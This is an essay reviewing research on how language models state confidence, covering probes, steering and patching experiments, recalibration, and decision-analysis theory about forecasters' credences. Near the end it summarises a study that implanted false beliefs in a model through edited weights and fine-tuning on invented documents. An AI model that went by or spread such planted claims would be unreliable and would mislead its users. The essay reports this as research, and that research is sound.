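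Qwen is the stronger model, which could hide a small advantage for self-prediction. Averaging over the two models removes this problem, because each counts once as a self-predictor and once as an outsider. With only the question as input, the average AUROC was 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for predicting the other model. Self-prediction also led by 0.009 and 0.005 in two pairs of smaller models in the same study. Any benefit from private information here is therefore very small.

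When the predictor also saw the response, models judging another model's answers did better than models judging their own, averaging 0.830 against 0.813. A likely reason is that a model judging its own answer relies on the same mistaken knowledge that produced it, while another model makes different mistakes. Results without fine-tuning fit this explanation. Among five small models, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, including its own, but its AUROC was lowest on its own answers (0.794, compared with 0.819 to 0.844 on the other models' answers).

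Xiao and colleagues' shared predictor, the Qwen3-8B classifier trained on eight models' answers, also suggests that such predictors learn from public information. Its accuracy was on average 2.2 percentage points higher than that of predictors trained on one model each, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. It even predicted Qwen3-8B's own answers better than a Qwen3-8B trained only on those answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. The shared predictor had somewhat of an advantage because it trained on all eight records, while each of the others trained on only one. Still, a predictor can't have private information about seven other models, so most of what it learned must be available to an outsider.

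The researchers removed parts of the input to find out what the predictors use. Accuracy fell when they hid the wording of the response, and fell again when they hid the chosen answer. So the predictors used both how a model phrases its answers and their own knowledge to check those answers. Even when given only the question, the shared predictor was about two percentage points more accurate than the single-model ones, which suggests that many of the same questions are hard for different models.

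### Questions on which the models disagree

That overlap in difficulty could also hide private information. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions.

Suppose Gemma and Llama are both right on 50 of 100 questions and both wrong on 30, while on the other 20 one is right and the other wrong. A predictor given only a list of which questions Gemma gets right could use it to predict which ones Llama gets right. It would be correct on 80 questions and wrong on the 20 where the models differ. Gemma's private information can therefore substitute for Llama's on most questions.

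Ashuach and colleagues built their test around such disagreements. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained a linear probe on its hidden state at the end of the question, before it began to answer, to predict whether its answer would be correct. They trained other probes to predict whether that model's answer would be correct from other models' hidden states for the same question.

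On the full test sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage, in line with Xiao and colleagues' results. The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions where the two models disagreed. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because one model's success there always means the other's failure, and a probe could have exploited that by inverting its prediction. A model's own states now predicted its correctness better for factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but not for mathematics.

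The factual advantage is small. Ashuach and colleagues found that the model's own states closed about 5% of the distance to a perfect AUROC. In a follow-up that added the larger Qwen3-32B as a source of outside predictions, the three original models gained between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, and between 0.03 and 0.08 at the best single layers. The paper's percentages also imply that probes on a model's own states had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57, averaged over layers, which is close to chance on the questions where private information should matter most.

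Part of the gap may come from systematic errors by outside probes rather than from informative private states. If Gemma's hidden state indicates whether Gemma will succeed, a probe that uses it to predict Llama's success will tend to be wrong where the two models disagree. Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that the questions on which models disagree are harder, and reply that greater difficulty should have hurt both kinds of probe equally. That reply does not rule out systematic errors by outside probes. But for Gemma's state to cause such errors, it must contain information specific to Gemma's own success. The test therefore supports the existence of private information about facts better than it supports any estimate of how useful that information is.

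On factual questions, a model's own states had no advantage in the early layers. The advantage began roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew from there. This pattern also fits an explanation based on memory, in which the signal reflects whether a particular model has retrieved a particular fact.

Much of the factual signal, though, seems to come from the names in a question. When the researchers kept only the names and nouns, probes retained 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on factual questions. A familiar name could be a public sign that a question is easy, or a private sign that this model has learned about that person. This test doesn't show which, because the researchers did not compare models on the questions where the models disagree.

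The absence of a gap in mathematics is harder to interpret. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that a problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any model can detect. But their probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had done any working. Private information about the answer might arise only later, for example when a calculation starts to go wrong, and these probes would miss it. The disagreement sets for one of the two mathematics datasets were also small, at 142 to 216 questions per pair.

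### How Gemma arrives at its stated confidence

A probe can find a signal that the model never uses when it states its confidence. To learn what the stated confidence depends on, researchers have to change the model's internal states and see whether the stated confidence changes.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested Gemma 3 27B, mostly on TriviaQA. They showed the model a question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break and then instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow. If that state influences the rating, the model must have begun assessing the answer before it reached the instructions.

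In a steering test, the researchers took 50 correct answers, 25 with the highest confidence ratings and 25 with the lowest, and computed the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. Adding this difference at the line break in other prompts raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The same change at the next token had no effect. At the line break, steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the last token before the rating, it worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the signal forms at the line break and later moves to the end of the prompt.

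In a patching test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages taken from other prompts. Answers that had received high ratings then received the lowest one. Next, the researchers restored the original hidden state at the line break in a single layer, leaving the answer corrupted. This recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. So the state at the line break contains enough information to restore part of the original rating, even when the model can't read the answer.

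That state might contain only the answer's content, so the researchers also swapped states between questions. Stated confidence fell when a question with a high rating received the line-break state from one with a low rating, and rose when the swap went the other way. Swaps between questions with similar ratings introduced just as much content from another question but had much less effect. The line-break state therefore carries a confidence signal that still affects stated confidence when moved to a different question.

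Kumaran and colleagues also cut connections between tokens. Cutting the last token's direct connections to the question and answer changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more than a control cut did. In a shorter prompt, cutting the last token's connection to the line break changed the rating about 21% of the time. These modest effects suggest that the model uses several routes, and the researchers describe the line break as the dominant one.

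The signal contains more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Changing the state just before the answer, from which the model generates the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from the process that produced the answer.

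But the signal is not more accurate just because it contains more information than token probabilities. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Some of the extra 38% could therefore be bias, such as a tendency to rate certain kinds of answer too highly. The researchers mention evidence that models become more confident in an answer because they have chosen it.

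Even if a model uses an internal signal, another model that reads the same question and answer might form much the same assessment, and Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that it often would. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments show that stated confidence depends on an assessment inside the model, but they did not test whether another model could make that assessment equally well.

The main results held up in Qwen2.5-7B and on two other datasets, but only partly in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Patching and swapping the line break changed its confidence too, but erasing the information there did not. The model could probably still get that information from its written reasoning, where it was spread along the text and strongest near the end.

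### Confidence in whatever the model said

*Wired for Overconfidence* looked for the parts of a model that push stated confidence too high, using two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2. The researchers collected wrong answers that the models had rated highly, replaced each with the right answer, and kept the cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings. They traced the drop to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Cutting fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

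These components raise confidence in the answer the model gave, whether or not it is true. The researchers tested this by trying other replacements. When the question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen had answered "architect", and the right answer was "politician". If the components responded to truth, replacing "architect" with "priest", which is also wrong, should have made little difference. Across all the cases, however, plausible wrong answers lowered the preference for high ratings by 7.7 units, almost as much as the 8.5 for right answers. Unrelated phrases such as "board game" lowered it by 8.7.

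They also overlap little with the components that retrieve facts. Only about three of the ten most important ones appeared in both groups. Reducing their influence improved calibration, cutting the ECE of the larger Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. The study measured ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall.

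The models' confidence may still depend partly on whether an answer is correct. The researchers selected cases in which confidence fell after the replacement. In other cases, the right answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. A separate mechanism may respond to correctness but be outweighed by the one that inflates confidence.

In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) report a more basic fault in stated confidence, which often hardly depends on the answer. They gave Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B several different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each confidence level. For many pairs of answers, the probabilities were nearly identical. In the paper's examples for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the untrained models' confidence also stayed high when meaningless padding replaced the answer. These models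 seemed to rate the question, or just to produce a high number by default.

This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' patching test, in which Gemma 3 27B's confidence collapsed when they corrupted the answer. The models and prompts differ, though, and that test used only answers with high ratings. It also conflicts with the large drops in *Wired for Overconfidence*, but the researchers selected those cases because the drops were large. Seo and colleagues likewise found a minority of answer pairs with very different confidence. How much a model's stated confidence depends on its answer probably varies between models and between questions, but the researchers did not run the same test on the same models.

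Other work finds that a model's internal state often indicates whether an answer is correct better than its stated confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance, and describes the problem as a failure to read out information the model already has. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, reach the same conclusion. They found that the direction in a model's hidden state that tracks accuracy is at right angles to the one that tracks stated confidence, so a change along the first does not affect the second. They then estimated accuracy from the hidden state and steered the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7.

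The unused signal may not be the model's own uncertainty. A probe is trained with an answer key and may pick up signs that a question is hard, which any model's hidden states would contain. Ashuach and colleagues' comparison suggests that such probes mostly detect these signs.

Some recent models state much more informative confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 on TriviaQA. These figures are very uncertain because each model answered only 99 questions and made only eight or nine mistakes. Rewording the request for confidence moved the stated confidence across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers, although the answers stayed the same. The researchers caution that stated confidence may be learned rhetoric rather than a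 reflection of internal uncertainty. Their experiment could not distinguish the two because it used only the models' text.

### What training changes

Most of these experiments used models not specifically trained for calibration. They show that a model contains information about whether its answers are correct, and some show that its stated confidence draws on an internal assessment, but they don't show that training for calibration teaches the model to use more of that information.

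There is little direct evidence, but Seo and colleagues provide some. Their training method, also called ADVICE, gives a model a right and a wrong answer to the same question, both generated by the model itself. The loss pushes the model to give the right answer clearly higher confidence than the wrong one, and to make the two confidences add up to 100%. Because both answers in a pair are to the same question, the model has to use the answer to satisfy this loss and can't do it by learning which questions are hard.

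After training on one to two thousand such pairs from TriviaQA, the models' confidence depended more on the answer. When Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with padding, stated confidence now fell considerably. The models also directed more attention to the answer while producing their confidence. Discrimination improved as well, including on datasets that the training had not used:

| Model | Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after |
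|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 0.527 | 0.774 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU (new) | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| Gemma-2-9B | LogiQA (new) | 0.509 | 0.578 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.562 | 0.770 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU (new) | 0.508 | 0.692 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LogiQA (new) | 0.505 | 0.579 |

Seo and colleagues conclude that ignoring the answer is the main cause of overconfidence. Their comparison with *ConfTuner*, which trains on right-or-wrong marks with a Brier score, makes this less certain. For Gemma-2-9B, *ConfTuner*'s AUROCs (0.827, 0.757 and 0.714) were higher than ADVICE's on all three datasets, although it has no term that contrasts two answers to the same question. *ConfTuner* may have made confidence depend on the answer in some other way, but Seo and colleagues ran the padding and attention tests only on ADVICE and the untrained models.

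The ADVICE results show that training can change what a model's stated confidence depends on. But any other model can also read the answer and judge whether it looks right, as Xiao and colleagues' predictors did. A model could therefore pass the padding test by becoming a better judge of answers in general, without using any private information about how it arrived at its own answer.

Training can also fail to connect stated confidence to an available signal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to base its stated confidence on how much its samples agree. The paper's title calls the outcome a "pre-registered negative result", followed by a "post-hoc rescue".

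Xiao and colleagues' first experiment is still the closest evidence for a direct comparison between a trained model and an outsider. They trained Llama3-70B on its own graded answers, much as Kapoor and colleagues trained their models, and an outsider trained on the same grades did about as well. However, they measured confidence as the probability of the word "yes" rather than as a number the model wrote, and they did not separately score the questions on which the two models disagreed. None of these studies used the disagreement test, steering, patching or swapping on a model trained with RLCR or CalibSFT. RLCR's better ranking on new tasks could therefore come from the model's private information about its own answers, or from a more general ability to judge answers, which another model could also learn.

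## Is a number corrected from outside still the model's confidence?

Suppose a model writes "90%" beside many of its answers, and a developer changes every 90% to 60% because only 60% of those answers are right. The 60% may be the model's credence, its own degree of belief, which the model had misreported, or it may be the developer's estimate put in place of that credence.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish measuring a credence from eliciting a probability. Measuring a credence means finding out how confident the model actually is in some proposition. Eliciting a probability means getting a useful number from the model by any signal that works, whether or not it corresponds to a belief. They argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence usually intend to measure it, because they want models to be honest about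 their internal states. Lin and colleagues, for example, warned that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

Good calibration therefore doesn't show that anyone has measured a credence. A developer chooses a fixed map by comparing its output with right-or-wrong marks, not with the model's beliefs. In the earlier example of twenty answers, stating 55% every time gave an ECE of zero, but that doesn't show the model was 55% sure of each answer.

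### Does a model have a natural temperature?

Keeling and Street's argument about temperature concerns the setting a user picks when generating text, which changes the probabilities just as temperature scaling does. Suppose a model is asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and, at a temperature of 1, answers "Yes" with 90% probability and "No" with 10%. At 0.5, the probability of "Yes" rises to almost 99%. Someone who asks the question a hundred times and counts the answers will get a different result at each setting, although the weights are the same. If the model has a credence, it is presumably stored in those weights, so a setting chosen by the user can distort the evidence about it.

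They suggest that the temperature used in training, usually 1, is the one setting that isn't arbitrary, because training adjusted the probabilities at that temperature to reduce errors in predicting the next token. For the same reason, they recommend sampling from the full distribution instead of cutting off unlikely tokens.

This reasoning counts against reading a temperature-scaled probability as the model's credence. A developer who chooses a temperature of 2 because it fits an answer key moves away from 1, the one value with some claim to be the model's own. That claim is weaker for today's chat models than for models trained only to predict text, because reinforcement learning changes the same probabilities for other reasons, such as making the answers people prefer more likely. After that, a temperature of 1 no longer clearly gives the model's estimate of anything. Keeling and Street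 say only that it removes a distortion, and they find no account of why the spread of a model's answers should reflect its credence.

Token probabilities raise a further problem because they apply to tokens, whereas credences apply to propositions. A researcher can add up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "sure", and ignore irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". But the model may also assign some probability to "probably", and it is unclear how to combine 70% for "Yes" with 12% for "probably" into one degree of belief. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities. A fixed recalibration map can't determine which number represents the model's confidence, because it takes one of those numbers as its input.

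Keeling and Street (2024) conclude that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Probes can predict from a model's hidden state, better than chance, whether a statement is true, so the model contains information about truth. But that information need not work like a belief or come in degrees. Behavioural studies from 2026 have strengthened the case that models have something like credences.

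### What decision analysts did with human experts

The same question arose decades ago about people. Suppose a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, and it has rained on 70% of the days when he gave that figure. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, treats the forecaster's figure as evidence. The decision maker describes what he knows about the expert, then uses Bayes' theorem to incorporate the expert's opinion into his own. *Combining Expert Judgments*, a 1977 sequel, proves a simple rule for an uncertain quantity such as tomorrow's rainfall. If the expert is calibrated, the decision maker should multiply the expert's probability distribution by his own prior distribution and rescale the product to add up to 1. The result is the decision maker's own probability, and someone with a different prior would get a different result from the same expert.

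*Calibration and the Expert Problem* goes further and suggests that calibration can't usefully be defined without reference to a decision maker. In Shen's results, for example, a stated 90% needed very different corrections on school science questions and on TruthfulQA. An analyst who doesn't know which set a question comes from has to use the same correction for both. The corrected figure for the same stated confidence therefore depends on what the analyst knows.

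Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, set out both readings of a corrected number in one model. Let $A$ be the event, $q$ the probability that the forecaster states, and $\pi$ an underlying, coherent probability that he has but may report badly. "Coherent" means that his probabilities obey the laws of probability. An investigator can then estimate either of two things:

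$$p(\pi \mid q) \propto p(q \mid \pi)\,p(\pi) \quad\text{(internal approach)},$$

$$p(A \mid q) \propto p(q \mid A)\,p(A) \quad\text{(external approach)}.$$

The internal approach estimates what the forecaster really thinks. The external approach gives the investigator's own probability of the event after hearing the forecast. A fixed recalibration map is external because it estimates the chance that an answer is right given the model's stated confidence.

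The two approaches can still give the same number. If the forecaster's statement depends on the event only through $\pi$, then

$$p(A \mid q) = \sum_{\pi} p(A \mid \pi)\,p(\pi \mid q).$$

The corrected figure equals the average of the forecaster's underlying probability $\pi$ given the reported probability $q$ if $p(A \mid \pi) = \pi$, that is, if the investigator would adopt $\pi$ on learning it. For a language model, the corrected figure is therefore also the best estimate of the model's credence if its credences are already calibrated and only its reports are miscalibrated.

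When that condition fails, the two approaches can move the number in opposite directions. In one of Lindley and colleagues' examples, the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. He expects the forecaster's underlying log-odds to average 1 before wet days and −1 before dry ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and expects a random reporting error with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the forecaster says "82%", the internal estimate is 80%, because a high figure probably contains some upward error, but the external estimate is 92%, because this forecaster's beliefs are too cautious.

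An investigator can't recover the forecaster's underlying probability of 80% from a record of forecasts and outcomes. On wet days, the stated log-odds have a variance of 1.25, with 1 from the forecaster's beliefs and 0.25 from reporting error, but any other split with the same total would fit the record equally well. If there were no reporting error, the underlying probability would be the stated 82%. If the beliefs had a variance of 0.25 and the reporting error a variance of 1, it would be about 72%. The investigator's own probability of rain is 92% in every case. Similarly, a developer with an answer key can estimate very precisely how likely a model's answer is to be correct without being able to determine the model's credence.

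### Why a coherent forecaster expects no correction

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, asked how a forecaster should view his own calibration. Each day, the forecaster gives a probability for an event the next day, calculated from a single coherent distribution and everything he has learned so far. An observer then picks days to check, using any rule that relies only on what the forecaster knew when he made each forecast. Among the days picked up to day $k$, let $p_k$ be the share on which the event happened and $\pi_k$ the average forecast. Dawid proved that the forecaster must give a probability of 1 to

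$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0$$

if the number of days picked grows without limit. The observer could pick all the days with a forecast near 30%, so the forecaster must be certain that the event will happen on about 30% of them in the long run.

This certainty is the forecaster's belief, and the weather may not match it. Joseph Kadane pointed out in a published comment that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent.

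Dawid concluded from the theorem that a forecaster who adjusts his next forecast because of his poor record is incoherent, since he already had the record when he made that forecast and should have taken it into account. Dawid doubted that any coherent distribution could take past results into account well enough to make miscalibration impossible, and Oakes (1985) proved that no such distribution exists.

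The theorem applies less directly to language models. A deployed model usually gets no feedback on which of its earlier answers were right, and a new conversation normally starts without that record. The developer has the record, so the model's 90% and the developer's 60% don't contradict each other. They rest on different information, and it is natural to regard the 60% as the probability held by the better-informed party. Dawid considered the dilemma harmless for "a constructed statistical system", such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users trust it only tentatively and modify it when it fails. They can modify the program without deciding what it believed.

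### Can the corrected numbers all be probabilities?

Even if each corrected figure is accurate on average, the figures may not fit together. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, proved how little room there is. They assume that

- the correction $f$ depends only on the number originally assigned,
- the original numbers obey the laws of probability,
- the corrected numbers obey them too, and
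- there are $n$ equally likely events, exactly one of which will happen.

Each event originally has probability $1/n$, so each gets $f(1/n)$. The corrected numbers must add up to 1, which gives $f(1/n) = 1/n$. An event that combines $k$ of them originally has probability $k/n$, and its corrected probability must be the sum of its parts:

$$f\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\right) = k\,f\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right) = \frac{k}{n}.$$

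The correction therefore leaves these values unchanged. If the forecaster also has a continuous distribution for some quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, suitable events exist for every $n$, and $f$ must leave every rational probability between 0 and 1 unchanged.

Temperature scaling each stated probability separately can produce probabilities that no longer add up to 100%. For example, if a model gives four possible outcomes 25% each, a temperature of 2 raises each figure to about 37%, and the total to 146%.

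One solution is to let the correction depend on more than the number. A forecaster who predicts rain too often can change 80% for rain to 70% and 20% for no rain to 30%, as long as he doesn't apply the same rule to every 80%. Another solution is to adjust all the options together. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, use a single parameter to recalibrate a forecaster's entire distribution. The original form of temperature scaling also uses one parameter to adjust a whole list of options, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

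Adjusting the options together does not remove the problem, however, because the results depend on how someone divides the options. Suppose a model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales:

| | A | B | C | "B or C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Temperature 2, three options | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
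| Temperature 2, B and C merged first | 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 |

The event "B or C" has a probability of 0.59 in one corrected row and 0.50 in the other. No temperature for the merged list would make the two values match, since two equal options stay equal at every temperature. The values matched before the correction, so the correction created the conflict. If the corrected numbers were the model's credences, the model would have two different credences in one proposition, depending on how the developer wrote the list.

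Temperature scaling could still make the model's figures match its accuracy perfectly on questions that always have the same format, so the example does not show that the method calibrates badly. A developer could also avoid the conflict by always correcting the probabilities for the most detailed list of options and adding them to get the probability of a merged option, although someone still has to decide which list is the most detailed. The example also leaves open whether the original 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 were credences. It assumes that the model would give the merged option exactly 0.5, but a real model computes a new probability for every new list.

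In practice, models' original numbers often break the laws of probability. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Freedman and Toni's finding that models don't report credences that satisfy basic axioms. Kadane and Fischhoff's theorem allows recalibration in that case, because one of its assumptions is false. The correction then has no coherent set of credences to preserve.

Some researchers have tried to recover coherent probabilities from models that report incoherent ones. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu and Yan (2025) trained a network to compress a model's embeddings, its internal representations of text, while requiring the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. The recovered probabilities were more coherent than the ones the models reported, and they were close to the true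 values. This resembles the internal approach of Lindley and colleagues, who compare the investigator to a surveyor using the laws of geometry to reconcile inconsistent measurements. But the training imposed the coherence, so it is weak evidence that the model already had these probabilities. Their closeness to the true values shows that they are useful, but an external estimate would be useful too.

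### The thermometer with a known bias

On one view, a number corrected from outside can still be the model's confidence. If a thermometer always reads three degrees high, subtracting three degrees recovers the room's temperature, and the result is still the thermometer's measurement, not its owner's opinion. Similarly, a model could have a credence of 60% but habitually write "90%", and the developer's recalibration map would undo the habit.

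The small models in Shen's study stated high confidence even on tasks they were bad at, and Miao and Ungar found that hidden states track accuracy separately from stated confidence. Both findings suggest that a model represents its accuracy better internally than in the number it writes.

Kadane and Fischhoff accept that a correction can make such numbers more useful, but they doubt that one rule can do it, because people turn a feeling of confidence into a number differently depending on the task. People who expect to get about 70% of the questions right tend to state figures near that level. This makes them overconfident on a hard test, where they get 60% right, and underconfident on an easy one, where they get 80%. A correction fitted to the hard test would lower the figures on the easy test, which were already too low. RLCR's errors on new datasets followed a similar pattern.

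The thermometer comparison has a more basic weakness. The owner corrects the thermometer against the room's temperature, which it is supposed to measure, but a developer compares a model's stated confidence with whether its answers are right, not with what the model believes. If a person always guesses that a room is three degrees warmer than it is, subtracting three from the guess gives the room's temperature, but the person may sincerely believe the higher figure. The subtraction recovers the person's belief only if they know the right temperature and misreport it.

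The thermometer reply holds if the model's credence is accurate and the error arises in how the model reports it, because the recalibration map then recovers the credence. But if the credence itself is too high, the map replaces it with a lower number.

### Telling recovery from replacement

The missing evidence has to come from something other than the answer key, most obviously the model's behavior. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests could be used here, with the break-even chance of being correct set at 75% in one round and 50% in another. The test would use answers that the model marks 90% and the recalibration map corrects to 60%. A model that tries to maximize points should submit these answers in both rounds if its credence is 90%, but only in the second if its credence is 60%. If its choices fit neither figure, it may not have a single credence that guides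 them.

The test needs stakes with a known break-even point. Showing that a model tends to withhold its less confident answers isn't enough, because recalibrating with an increasing map keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models act on some form of confidence. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, a thousand factual questions with four options each, then asked the same questions again and allowed the models to abstain. The temperature-scaled probability from the first round predicted which questions a model would skip in the second. Its effect was about ten times as large as those of alternative explanations, such as the question's topic and wording. Steering Gemma's internal state towards high confidence also made it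 abstain less often, and steering it the other way made it abstain more.

This makes it more plausible that models have credences in Keeling and Street's sense, which requires a state that helps to explain behaviour. It doesn't show that the temperature-scaled number is the right measure of that state, because the statistical model used the data to estimate the threshold at which each language model abstains. A change of scale would mostly have shifted that estimate.

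Another of their results suggests that the model may act on more than the number that best predicts correctness. Verbalized confidence was worse than the token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet it improved predictions of when the model would abstain, in all four models. The researchers also decoded Gemma's internal activity just before it answered and found that each measure captured only part of a richer internal signal. Recalibrating one measure therefore can't recover the information it leaves out.

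Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, come closer to the needed test. They asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model gave one numerical probability, two ratings and thirteen yes-or-no decisions. Some of the decisions were equivalent forms of the same choice. For example, a model could be told to act if the probability is above 20%, told that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. All three have a break-even point of 20%.

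They then tested whether one hidden number $z$ per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could account for all sixteen responses. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the chance of acting was

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(\text{act} \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

Under this form, the model acts half the time at a threshold that can be computed from $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ and compared with the one in the instructions. The scale of $z$ comes from assuming that the model's stated probability equals $z$ on average, so the comparison shows whether the model's decisions and stated probabilities use the same scale.

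For the most capable models, the hidden number predicted new responses well, and the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the paper plots, also came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B still seemed to use a shared hidden number, but their thresholds differed between equivalent forms of the same decision. For instance, they often needed a higher probability before accepting a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities, though the two also note that caution about bets could be ordinary risk aversion.

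The weaker models support the thermometer reply better, because the numbers they give appear to differ from their beliefs. But to recover those beliefs, a researcher would need a separate correction for each way of asking, and would have to fit each correction to the models' choices instead of an answer key.

It is also unclear whether the belief belongs to the model or to a single run of it. When the researchers had two models reason about a case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probability depended on the reasoning that preceded it. A fixed recalibration map fitted to many runs averages over these differences.

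These experiments concern events in the world, not whether the model's own answer is right, and the instructed thresholds ran only from 5% to 33%. No comparable test has covered the high confidences that recalibration usually lowers. If a model's decisions match its stated probabilities, correcting those probabilities can make them more accurate but will make them a worse guide to what the model will do. The corrected number would then be a replacement for the model's confidence, even if it were well calibrated.

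## Does training the calibration in make it the model's own?

A developer can move temperature scaling into the weights without training anything. This is a problem for the simple view that a correction belongs to the model if it is inside the weights and to the analyst if it is outside. Keeling and Street come close to that view when they presume that a model's weights encode its credences, if it has any.

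### Moving the temperature inside

The last layer of a language model turns its final hidden state $h$ into logits, $z = Wh + b$, where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a bias that some models leave out. Temperature scaling divides the logits by $T$ before the softmax, and

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Wh+b}{T}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W}{T}\,h + \frac{b}{T}\right).$$

Dividing every weight and bias in that layer by $T$ therefore gives exactly the same probabilities as the outside program. (Some models share these weights with the input layer, so the developer has to make a separate copy first.) If being inside the model were enough to make the calibration the model's own, this edit would turn the analyst's estimate into the model's credence without changing any probabilities.

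Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 is not an arbitrary setting, because training adjusted the model's probabilities at that temperature. The edited model gives the corrected probabilities at a temperature of 1, but nobody trained it at its new scale. By their reasoning, the original probabilities are still the better candidate for the model's own confidence, and a user can recover them by sampling at a temperature of $1/T$.

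The one difference between the two versions is that the edited layer also affects which tokens the model writes, while an analyst who rescales recorded probabilities leaves the model's text unchanged. At $T = 2$, a model that used to answer "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time now answers "No" 25% of the time. The effect compounds over longer answers. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the model has a 99% chance of writing its preferred token and only one alternative. Its chance of writing all 20 preferred tokens falls from 82% to 15%. A model that always writes its most probable token is unaffected. The correction changes the model's behavior only by making it more erratic. It doesn't make the model decline a question or recheck a calculation when its confidence is low.

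A similar trick works for verbalized confidence. If "90" and "60" are single tokens, a developer can swap their rows in the final layer, and the model will write "60%" wherever it would have written "90%", and vice versa. The correction is then in the weights, but it affects every use of those numbers, so the model will also write that 45 times 2 is 60.

Research on implanting facts in models has found that changing the weights doesn't guarantee anything like a belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. They tested whether the model used a claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to the claim when challenged. Models whose weights were edited directly mostly failed these tests. Models fine-tuned on 40,000 invented documents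 consistent with the claim often passed, even when told that their training had included something false. But a model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems and then called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues studied facts, not confidence, but their approach suggests how to judge a trained confidence. It has a better claim to be the model's own if

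- it guides what the model does, such as declining to answer or checking its work,
- it stays the same when someone asks for it in a different way,
- it fits with the model's confidence in other answers, and
- it changes when the model's evidence changes.

A confidence can meet each of these to some degree, and meeting one is no guarantee of meeting the others.

### Does the number decide when a model holds back?

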